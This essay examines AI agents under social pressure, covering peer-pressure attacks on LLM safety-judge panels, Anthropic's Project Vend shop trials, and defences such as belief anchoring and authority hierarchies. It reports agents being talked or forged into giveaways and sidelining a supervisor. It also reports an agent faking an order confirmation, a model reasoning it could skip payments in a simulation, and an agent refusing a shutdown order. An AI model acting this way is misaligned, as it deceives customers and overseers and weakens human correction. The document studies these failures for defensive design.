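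*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measured both problems. Six open-weight models judged whether items such as a question about gutting a fish were unsafe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four judged it unsafe. Each model judged the item alone and then again after reading six lines from supposed peers. Hu and Qu wrote these lines, so the models never saw one another's votes. The table shows how often the panel flagged harmless items, and how often it would have done so if the models' errors had been independent.

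| What the models read | Average model | Panel | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peer message | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six peers who called the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The models' errors were correlated before anyone put pressure on them. When the models judged alone, the panel made two and a half times as many false alarms as independent errors would have produced, because the same items misled several models. Under pressure, the panel erred mainly because the message made nearly every model more likely to err. At those error rates, a majority would almost always be wrong even if the errors were independent. Votes cast after the message would show little sign of correlation by themselves, but votes from a mixture of cases with and without the message would be correlated.

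When a message contradicted a model's judgement, the model switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel's miss rate for harmful items therefore rose only slightly under pressure, from 6.3% to 7.7%. An attacker could use such a message to block harmless content much more easily than to get harmful content approved.

Models were more likely to call a harmful item safe when Hu and Qu replaced the six peers with one supposed senior authority who said it was safe. Among items each model had correctly flagged, Qwen2.5 7B changed its answer 99% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 76%, and two others about 33%, while the remaining two never did. If all six had flagged an item and then changed their answers independently at these rates, fewer than four would still flag it about 44% of the time. A single message with a claimed title could therefore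 defeat a six-model vote that requires four votes to flag an item.

These models are small and no longer new. In a smaller test of proprietary models with the peer message, GPT-4.1 mini changed 8% to 20% of its correct judgements of harmless items, depending on the collection, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini changed 12% to 58%. A panel of current models might do much better, but testing how accurate each member is when working alone would not show that. If the furniture maker's six agents voted on whether to tell the customer about the forgotten order, the result would depend on whether they had all read the manager's message first.

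## What happened when people pressed a shop-running agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose what to stock in a small fridge, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, restocked the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

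Under its system prompt, Claudius owned the shop, was responsible for making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. As customers, they had no authority over the business, so they could only argue and make repeated requests.

### Discounts and free goods

Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and it then let other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that some employees made up their own codes and that one of them got 100% off. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson recalled that Claudius gave free chips to a customer who said he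 was poor and had lost his food stamps.

These customers gave reasons of a sort. A shopkeeper might well feed someone who is hungry, and a customer can fairly ask for the lower price a colleague paid. But Claudius couldn't check the story about food stamps, and an appeal to equal treatment works only after the shop has made an exception for someone else, so each concession gave the next customer a better argument.

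One employee argued for profit instead, and Claudius agreed as readily as it did with people who wanted free chips. The employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic employees when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

The agent did not give in to every request. It refused to supply harmful substances and turned down a request for medieval weapons. These refusals fit the reversal condition in the averaging model if Claude's training gave it a large margin against causing harm, while its priority on profit came from one line of a prompt. But nobody measured those margins, and a joking request for weapons is much weaker pressure than weeks of haggling.

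The shop's losses are a poor measure of how much customers influenced Claudius, because Claudius was also bad at running a shop. On its worst day, the shop's net worth fell by 17% because Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without looking up the cost. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online. Accepting would have both pleased the customer and made a profit, so putting either aim first can't explain the decision.

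### A manager for the agent

Anthropic's second report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer trial in which the company changed many things at once. It moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it new instructions, a customer database, a web browser, a constant display of what it had paid for each item, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. Anthropic also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

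The change most relevant to social pressure was the addition of a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Andon Labs' founders say in Latent Space's *Reality*, another podcast interview, that they added it because Claudius tended to say yes when people asked for free things. They prompted Seymour to keep Claudius in line and to put profit first, which was the business's original aim.

Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers, but approved about eight times as many. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic doesn't give the dollar amounts, so the agents may have become less generous or may only have changed how they gave money away. In an invented example, cutting a hundred $2 discounts to twenty would save $160, but raising ten $10 refunds to thirty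 would cost $200.

According to the founders, Claudius would tell Seymour, its boss, that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough discussion, the two agents held the same view. Seymour's rank therefore gave it less influence than its designers expected. Petersson suspects that hours of conversation moved both agents back towards the helpful assistant behaviour they had learned in training. In the averaging model, this would mean that their shared training was an anchor with more weight than Seymour's prompt. But averaging can't explain why some of their overnight conversations ended in capital letters about "eternal transcendence", because neither agent started with a position close to that.

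Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive, Seymour. It is also hard to credit Seymour with the fall in discounts, because better prompts helped and customers had grown tired of asking for deals. Discounts might have fallen nearly as far if the same Claudius had run the shop without Seymour.

### Claimed votes and forged minutes

Claudius held a vote to name the new chief executive, later called Seymour, and it went badly wrong. One person claimed, through a supposed connection to Apple's Tim Cook, to be voting for all 164,000 Apple employees, and Claudius added 164,000 votes to that person's choice. Another employee said, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius announced that Mihir, a human, had been elected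 chief executive.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Anthropic reports that the project's overseers had to take back control, while Andon Labs' founders remember the new chief executive resigning the next day. The founders also remember him persuading Claudius that the vote was about who should hold the job, which would mean he won the position through a false claim about the rules. Anthropic's version suggests that Claudius confused the two questions, in which case nobody may have been trying to take the position.

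Anthropic then lent a machine to the Wall Street Journal to see how the setups from both phases would perform with hostile customers in an office Anthropic didn't control. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, led the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025).

The agent coped badly with pressure. It announced that everything in the machine was free and ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The team stopped the trial after three weeks, Wilkins reports in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) adds that journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), reports losses of more than $1,000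 from the office and newsroom trials.

According to a short summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Anthropic's AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, a supervising agent reduced the giveaways and briefly made the business profitable. But reporters used fabricated PDFs and board minutes to persuade the system to suspend profit-making and sideline the supervisor.

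Forged board minutes make it appear that the people entitled to set the shop's aims no longer want a profit, whereas a customer who pleads for a discount wants the agent to give profit less weight in one sale. A perfectly loyal manager would also stop charging if they believed the minutes. The supervisor offered little protection because its authority supposedly came from the board, so anyone who could impersonate the board could overrule it.

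Some of the people who interrupted these agents were right. Claudius and Seymour were about to agree to buy onions at a fixed price for delivery months later when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the deal. When Claudius offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius backed down. In each case a person stated a rule and the agent changed course, much as the newsroom's agent did when it read the forged minutes. But the onion law is real, and Claudius could have looked it up in its browser.

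### Which explanation fits

At least four explanations could account for these episodes, and each predicts a different result if someone intervenes.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent's ordering of values changed | It keeps giving things away after the pressure and any false beliefs are gone |
| It had a false belief about who was in charge | It restores prices when it learns that the minutes are forged |
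| It was eager to help whoever was asking | It makes the same concession to anyone, and agrees with people who argue for profit |
| It lost earlier instructions or decisions | It restores prices when someone repeats them |

A change of values has the least support. The newsroom's zero prices applied even to people who had not asked for them. A new priority would explain that, but so would a belief in the forged minutes. In the office, Claudius still accepted the case for profit when an employee made it. Petersson also noticed that a model would correctly call an act wrong or illegal if asked directly, yet could be tricked into doing it. That suggests its stated principles stayed the same while its behaviour changed. But stated values predict behaviour poorly, so they can't rule out a change in the priorities that guided its actions.

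Anthropic's preferred explanation is eagerness to help. It suspects that training made the agents act less like a business than like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This would explain why Claudius agreed with people on both sides of the discount question. It may also explain some dishonesty. Axel Backlund, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent would tell customers an order was on its way when it hadn't contacted the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for proof, the agent emailed itself a fake order confirmation and forwarded it. This resembles the case of the furniture maker's late table, except that no manager had told the agent to put anything above honesty. Backlund was unsure whether to call the false updates deception, forgetfulness or hallucination.

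False beliefs best explain the Apple votes and the forged minutes, but they can also arise without an attacker. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after its notes recorded another invented conversation, in which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it for an April Fool's joke. An explanation that Claudius made up and attributed to an authority seems to have changed its behaviour.

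Claudius may plausibly have resumed the discounts because it lost track of its plan to end them. The shop's full history was too long for its context, so it depended on notes, and Anthropic names memory as a substantial problem. But Claudius may also have remembered the plan and given in to new requests, and the published account doesn't settle which happened. Later agents have lost track of decisions. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself.

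An agent can disobey its manager because it hasn't read the manager's message. In 2026, Seymour told Claudius not to buy something because Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout. It completed the purchase and posted a cheerful report of it directly below Seymour's message.

Longer conversations were the most reliable way to fool Claudius. Backlund recalled that it usually resisted attempts of one or two messages, but a story built up over ten or more always seemed to work. There are several possible explanations. Under repeated averaging, the same source gains influence with each round. Claudius may also lose information as the customer's messages fill more of the context, or a longer story may be more convincing. Nobody repeated these conversations with the same number of messages from someone else.

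That missing comparison matters most for the idea that an endorser's standing changes an agent's priorities. Experiments that label a source as an expert or a fellow group member keep the message the same. In these trials, the person who claimed 164,000 votes also told a different story from the person who wanted free chips. The agents accepted unverified claims of authority, but the trials can't separate the effect of the claimed authority from the effect of the story.

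### Real shops and simulated ones

The trials did show that people invent new methods when old ones fail, which a fixed set of questions would probably have missed. No experiment on majorities or expert labels included forged board minutes, and a designer who tested Seymour only against Claudius's requests for leniency would not have learned that a document could remove Seymour altogether.

These stories can't show how often pressure works. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models and more than 500 users, but the best-known stories involve a handful of people. Failed attempts are less entertaining and less likely to be told on a podcast. Andon Labs' founders say they skim the agents' logs, sometimes with the help of models, and are probably missing things. Reporters who set out to break a vending machine also have an interest in succeeding.

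A simulation can provide the missing repeated runs. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending business for a year, and the score is the average bank balance from five runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $15,500 and Claude Opus 5 about $11,200. These figures allow a fair comparison of business skill, but they are little evidence of whether an agent would refuse a colleague who wants a free PlayStation, since an agent can earn a lot from simulated customers and still give in to a real one.

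Models may also treat a simulation as less serious. A slide from Andon Labs' talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Andon Labs' founders disagree about which setting is more realistic. Petersson has argued that an ordinary vending machine whose customers didn't know an AI ran it would behave more like the simulation than like the machines at AI companies, where researchers treat the agent as a toy. Backlund expects people to try to manipulate any agent they can talk to.

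The agent did better in a later newsroom trial. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it. This may reflect progress since the Journal trial, but Vendo had also been refusing requests for firearms and marijuana, and it may be harder to use a forged letter to get an agent to buy prohibited goods than to get it to lower its prices. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo still lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had never made.

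Another journalist told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused that too. The journalist was a customer with no obvious right to give the order, so refusing may have been correct. If Andon Labs had given the order, refusing would have meant resisting the people entitled to stop Vendo.

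## Making the agent hold to its own ordering

Vendo rejected a forged letter and also refused to hand control to a human, as an agent that rarely changes course for anyone would. Designers can aim for such an agent by lowering its susceptibility to everyone, meaning the share of its new position that comes from others. In the averaging example, the agent favours honesty by 0.2 and the manager favours loyalty by 0.8. A susceptibility below 0.2 would keep honesty first after one round, even if the agent gave the manager all its attention. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to decide whom to trust, but it weakens good corrections as much as bad ones.

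### Four ways to reduce movement

The simplest safeguard is a fixed statement of priorities in the system prompt, which the agent reads in every conversation. The statement works better if it also names the lower-priority values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tested prompts that listed the values a person held most strongly. The correlation between the person's profile and the model's responses was 0.295 with that list alone, and 0.363 when the prompt also listed lower-priority values. Both correlations are modest, so a written ordering only partly shapes the model's responses.

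Clearer instructions also help some models more than others. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents under pressure had a goal that involved spending a budget, and some system prompts told them explicitly to use all of it, including stocks they already held. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini kept to the goal consistently. Most other models strayed about as much as before or slightly less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash strayed marginally more.

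A written priority is weakest where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those two values. Someone able to add comments to the code could invent a security problem to get an agent to ignore a legitimate instruction. By the same logic, the furniture maker's agent would probably follow "honesty before loyalty" for longer than "loyalty before honesty", and someone could get it to abandon the loyalty-first rule by inventing a concern about honesty.

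Another safeguard is to have the agent record its own judgement before it sees anyone else's. This would help most with models that are easily swayed by others' verdicts. In the moral debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran, each verdict a model had already seen in the same round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by 9.2 for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds almost unchanged.

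The agent may also need to see what it recorded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had models answer a factual question, then showed them three scripted peers all giving the same wrong answer. One version kept the model's first answer in its context, while the other replaced it with the words "answer submitted".

| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
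| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% |

Seeing the earlier answer helped three of the models resist, but Llama gave in more often. The experiment does not show whether the visible answer helped as a reason or only as text to repeat. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a fuller record, in which the agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that it can check the reply against them.

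Ni and Zou also found that giving in did not always erase a model's original judgement. Their questions required an unstated middle step, such as identifying Spain to find "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". When models had switched to the peers' answer, the researchers could often still detect the original middle step in their internal activity. Artificially strengthening it restored the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place instead. This did not work in Gemma or Llama. Some agents may therefore comply while still holding their original view.

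Designers can also require an agent to cite a new reason for every change. The prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells agents to work through a problem again before reading what their peers wrote, and then to consider only objections that identify a specific wrong step. In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026), people specify in advance what would justify a change, and a gate outside the agent blocks any change that lacks validated evidence. *RAudit* (2026) proposes monitoring the whole group and raising an alarm when agents agree more but the evidence they cite overlaps less.

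Such rules suit factual disputes, where someone can object by pointing to a wrong number. "Loyalty comes first here" contains no step to check, so a strict gate would block it, which is the right result when the manager offers nothing else. But the forged board minutes in the newsroom trial gave the agent a new reason, and a gate would have stopped them only if someone had checked whether they were authentic.

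The last safeguard is to return the agent to the anchor between conversations, so that a view it reached under pressure doesn't become its new starting point. The designer can keep the agent's priorities in a file that conversations cannot change, while still letting the agent save facts about orders and customers. Useful lessons about priorities are then lost too, unless a person adds them to the file.

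### Beliefs stored outside the model

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, anchored agents' beliefs in simulated discussions by having a program, rather than the language model, decide whether they change. The program stores each agent's belief as a number. One model turns the number into speech, and another reads each message the agent hears and scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supports the first of two positions. The program then updates the belief by a fixed rule.

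The belief is a/(a + b), where a and b are running tallies of support for the two positions. The agent starts with tallies a₀ and b₀, whose sum, κ, is its prescribed stubbornness. After a message with score e, the tallies become

a₀ + f(a − a₀) + e  and  b₀ + f(b − b₀) + (1 − e)

The factor f is the share of earlier evidence kept after each new message. Akbar and colleagues set it to 0.7, so each new message reduces the weight of older messages but not of the starting tallies.

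Suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.8 that honesty should come before loyalty, and its manager keeps sending messages that score 0.

| Stubbornness (κ) | Belief after one message | Belief after many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

With κ above about 5.6, the agent keeps favouring honesty however many messages the manager sends, but only because it forgets earlier ones. If f were 1, every message would count forever, and even the agent with κ at 16 would stop favouring honesty at the tenth message.

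The researchers tested whether the setting holds after translation into language and back. They gave groups of 20 agents seven levels of κ, from 0.5 to 32, and estimated κ from how far each listener's belief moved towards the speaker's hidden belief. The estimates were in the right order for all four language models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were somewhat too low, with a κ of 32 estimated at 25 to 30, so the agents were slightly easier to persuade than their settings implied.

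The program does the updating, so the test measures how faithfully the models write and read opinions. It provides little evidence about whether a language model can itself be stubborn. With GPT-5.4 mini, agents' own ratings of their views closely matched the stored numbers, but the researchers did not give the agents tasks that might lead them to act against those numbers. They also used an invented policy question so that the models would have no prior opinion. A model trained to value honesty, however, might keep writing honest letters after its stored belief had moved to loyalty.

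The reading step can also introduce errors. Groups of very pliable agents whose opinions averaged 0.50 should have settled near that figure. They did with GPT-5.4, but ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because small misreadings in one direction added up. The researchers could see this drift in the stored numbers, but in an ordinary agent it would look like a change of mind.

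### Less movement and better judgement

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* tests whether a safeguard blocks bad influence more than good. Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or a majority favoured a right or wrong answer. On moral questions, the models abandoned a correct answer 37.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 36.8% of the time. A prompt telling them to judge independently of outside consensus cut these figures to 16.3% and 17.2%. Asking the models to reason first raised them to 50.7% and 51.0%.

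The prompts seem to change how often the models switch answers without making them more selective. However, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time on two-option questions, about the same as guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, whether a change counts as helpful or harmful is almost random, and the two rates will match however the model reasons. The factual questions are more informative because the models knew many of the answers. On those questions, the same prompt raised the average ratio of helpful to harmful changes from 1.59 to 1.95, so telling a model to think for itself can make it more selective when it has knowledge to rely on. The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4o.

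Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found a similar trade-off on factual questions without this problem. They tested 23 open-weight models and scored resistance and receptivity separately. Resistance was how often a model kept a right answer when its peers unanimously gave a wrong one, and receptivity was how often it dropped a wrong answer when its peers gave the right one. Five prompts that required an immediate answer all raised resistance but lowered receptivity. One of these prompts, which told the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name, did no better than the others.

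The strongest published prompt, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. If an agent and its peers disagree and one side is right, Reflection therefore raises the agent's accuracy only if the agent is right in more than about 66% of cases. An agent surrounded by manipulators might meet that condition, but one that works with careful colleagues probably would not.

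Reasoning before answering was the exception, raising resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On hard science questions and obscure facts, it raised one while lowering the other, as the prompts did. Hussain and Nielbo infer that a model becomes more selective only when it gains new information, which a derivation it can check provides. An agent can't derive a ranking of honesty and loyalty as it would a sum, but it can work out part of the case, such as whether an evasive reply would stop the customer from deciding in time to cancel.

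Training runs into the same difficulty. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user merely objected. On one fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 32.9 points less often but became about 50 points less likely to correct an error after reading good evidence. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both giving in and correcting errors, which would explain why suppressing one often damages the other. Training the models both to resist mere objections and to accept good evidence worked better. It improved both skills in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

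An agent can also be firm for poor reasons. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models' resistance in moral discussions depended on how close a proposal was to their own position, whether they already held the position, and how many others supported it. None of these factors is evidence that the position is right. An agent that defends honesty only because it mentioned honesty first would defend loyalty just as firmly if the manager had spoken to it before then.

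### When the right values change

An anchor can also become outdated. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose assistants learn their values and influence them in return. Social conditions drift, and people do best when their values suit the current conditions. At each step, the assistant moves its picture of the user's values a fraction r of the way towards the values the user now holds. The user is pulled both towards current conditions, with strength k, and towards the assistant's picture, with strength s. If conditions drift by d per step, the user ends up behind them by

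d(r + s)/(rk)

Without an assistant, the lag would be d/k. The table uses the model's default settings (d = 0.002, k = 0.05 and s = 0.1), so this lag would be 0.04. The last column follows from the rule for updating the assistant's picture.

| Assistant's learning rate (r) | User's lag | Share of the picture from the last three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 88% |

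A slow assistant serves values the user has partly left behind, and its influence slows the change in the user's values. Users may not notice, because they and the assistant still agree. A fast assistant adds little to the user's lag, but it bases its estimate of the user's values mostly on the last few steps. If the furniture maker spends three days with a persuasive friend who thinks customers deserve no explanations, an assistant with r at 0.5 will soon treat that view as hers.

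Tomašev and colleagues do not model such a friend, so the danger of following recent influence is an inference from their equations. They do warn that rapid updates could make an assistant's behaviour swing back and forth. Their model also assumes that social conditions always point in the right direction, and they acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people during a harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights. The model therefore can't identify the best learning rate, which depends on how often recent changes in a person's values are improvements. The assistant can't determine that by adjusting the rate.

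### Firm values and the power to correct them

The case for firmness is strongest when the people around an agent are wrong. *Model Integrity and Character* argues that integrity, or acting consistently from clear values, is a better basis for trust than compliance. An agent will meet situations its rules don't cover, and may work within a system that rewards bad conduct. The post includes among its examples Adolf Eichmann, who saw himself as the victim of a system he hadn't designed. On a much smaller scale, when the manager and every employee want to mislead the customer, the agent will tell her the truth only if it can resist all of them.

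But people with integrity keep to their values even when their friends beg them to stop, which is dangerous if those values are slightly wrong. Developers can't specify an agent's values perfectly, and a small error may matter more as the agent gains power and meets new situations. Suppose the furniture maker's agent has learned a version of honesty that requires it to tell each customer which employee made a mistake. The owner, the manager and the employee all object. Within the conversation, their objections look the same as a group pressing an agent with good values to lie, so an agent built to resist that pressure will also resist their objections.

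Designers can avoid part of this conflict by separating what an agent values from what it lets people do. An agent could keep ranking honesty first and decline to write a false letter, yet still accept new instructions that its owner adds through a proper channel, or stop work when she tells it to, without first being persuaded. This makes firmness much safer, because a mistaken agent can then do harm only until someone notices. It doesn't help if nobody notices or if the owner has bad intentions. The agent also needs to know who its owner is, and being hard to sway doesn't help it find out.

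### A test with two scores

A safeguard can make an agent more resistant to pressure and also damage its judgement, so a test should measure resistance to pressure that comes without reasons separately from responsiveness to good reasons. *BeliefScope* (2026) notes that studies of user influence usually hold the evidence fixed, so they can't show how a model weighs that influence against evidence. A test could give the furniture maker's agent many cases in which honesty and loyalty conflict, each with several versions of the next message.

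| Message | Example | What a sound agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Request to reconsider | "Please check your reply." | Keeps its decision |
| Bare pressure | "I'm your manager, and loyalty comes first." | Keeps its decision |
| Good reason, no pressure | An unsigned note that the employee was in hospital and wants this kept private | Explains the delay without naming him |
| Good reason with pressure | The same note from the manager, who insists | Makes the same change |
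| Bad reason with pressure | The manager insists that customers never care about delays | Keeps its decision |

The test should include cases where the agent's first decision is too evasive and a good reason would make it more open. Otherwise, an agent that always moved towards secrecy would seem responsive. People with no stake in the result should agree beforehand on which first decisions are sound and which reasons are good, and any case they can't agree on should be left out of the scores. The bare-pressure messages also need screening for evidence they contain by accident. *Pander Score* (2026) describes such a filter, along with questions chosen so that a user is unlikely to know anything relevant that the model doesn't.

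The resistance score would be the share of sound decisions that the agent kept under pressure alone, and the responsiveness score would be the share of unsound decisions that it corrected after being given a good reason. Testers should subtract the changes that a simple request to reconsider produces. They should also report the two scores separately, because an agent that never changed its decisions would score 100% on resistance and 0% on responsiveness, an agent that agreed with everyone would score the reverse, and both would average 50%. A ratio can also mislead, because it doesn't show how often the model responds at all. With the independence prompt in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Llama 3.1 70B followed harmful moral cues 0.9% of the time and helpful ones 0.5%, so it had almost stopped responding to either.

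After each message that gives the agent a good reason to make an exception, testers could remove the message and give the agent an unrelated case. The employee's stay in hospital justifies keeping his name out of one letter. If the agent then also hides a billing error from the next customer, it has treated a fact about one case as a reason to put loyalty first in every case.

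## Limiting the weight of any one source

An agent that rarely changes course resists both its owner and impostors. Designers can instead limit the relationship weight, w, that the agent gives to particular sources, without changing its overall susceptibility. In the averaging model, halving the manager's w protects the ranking from her as much as halving the agent's susceptibility would, but leaves the agent as open as before to everyone else. The designer then has to decide whose weight to limit and on which questions.

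### Authority fixed by role

AI companies already set some of these weights in advance, based on each source's role. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, last revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

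OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A user's request to be roasted therefore overrides a low-level default against abuse, but neither users nor developers can override the boundary against helping someone make a bomb.

Some text has no authority. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the order of authority in the February 2025 version as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. Untrusted text includes quoted documents and tool outputs, and another agent's message often reaches the model in one of these forms. The latest revision probably changed little here, since Mowshowitz found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

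Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as a description of Claude's intended values and the reasons behind them. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should trust Anthropic most, then operators (roughly what OpenAI calls developers), then users, though this is not a strict ranking. It should treat instructions from anyone else, including agents outside these roles, as information, not orders. Claude should doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and be warier of requests to drop a restriction than of requests to be more careful.

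Under either set of rules, a customer gains no authority by writing "I am from head office." An August 2026 update to the Model Spec, listed in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which can include a claimed job title. But a model can't tell from the words alone who wrote a message, so the software around it has to supply that information. The forged board minutes in the newsroom trial worked because nothing identified who wrote them.

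OpenAI's authority levels settle many conflicts by rank, whereas Anthropic relies more on Claude weighing the reasons. OpenAI has since moved some way towards Anthropic's approach. It writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America mentions new guidance on how conversations and memories should inform that understanding. An agent needs such evidence to serve people well, but relying on it also gives an employee who chats with the agent every day more chances to shape its picture of what the firm wants.

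Roles also depend on the channel a message comes through rather than the sender's job title. If the furniture maker's owner wrote the system prompt, she has a developer's authority. The manager and the employee type into the same chat, so both are users, and the manager has no more authority than the employee unless the prompt grants it. The customer's email may carry no authority, even though she has the most at stake. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the agent can refuse to take orders from the customer and still give her interests a great deal of weight. One of the five values in the revised Spec is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

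Assigning authority by role limits everyone except whoever is at the top. Mowshowitz objected that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had moved all its rules inside the chain of command, so whoever controlled the platform level could change the rest. Written rules also don't guarantee behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its current models don't fully reflect the October revision. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

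### Assigning a task and reranking values

Someone can control all of an agent's tasks without having any control over its values. In the averaging model, this means using a separate w for each question. The manager could have a weight of 1 on which letters the agent answers first and 0 on whether honesty outranks loyalty. The agent would then follow her instructions and keep its margin of +0.2. The Model Spec already has a version of this separation. Its October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) combined root-level rules with defaults that users or developers could override.

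In practice, the two kinds of authority are hard to keep apart, because a task can require a ranking without mentioning one.

| The manager's instruction | What it changes | A reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer complaints about late orders first." | The task | The manager can decide |
| "Don't name employees in letters." | What the agent discloses | The manager can decide, if the letters stay truthful |
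| "Tell her the supplier was late." | The truth of one letter | The agent declines |
| "From now on, loyalty comes before honesty." | The ranking | Only the owner can decide, through a separate channel |

The third instruction contains no statement about values, but an agent that follows it puts loyalty before honesty. A filter for statements about values would catch only the fourth instruction, so the agent has to consider what each task would require it to do.

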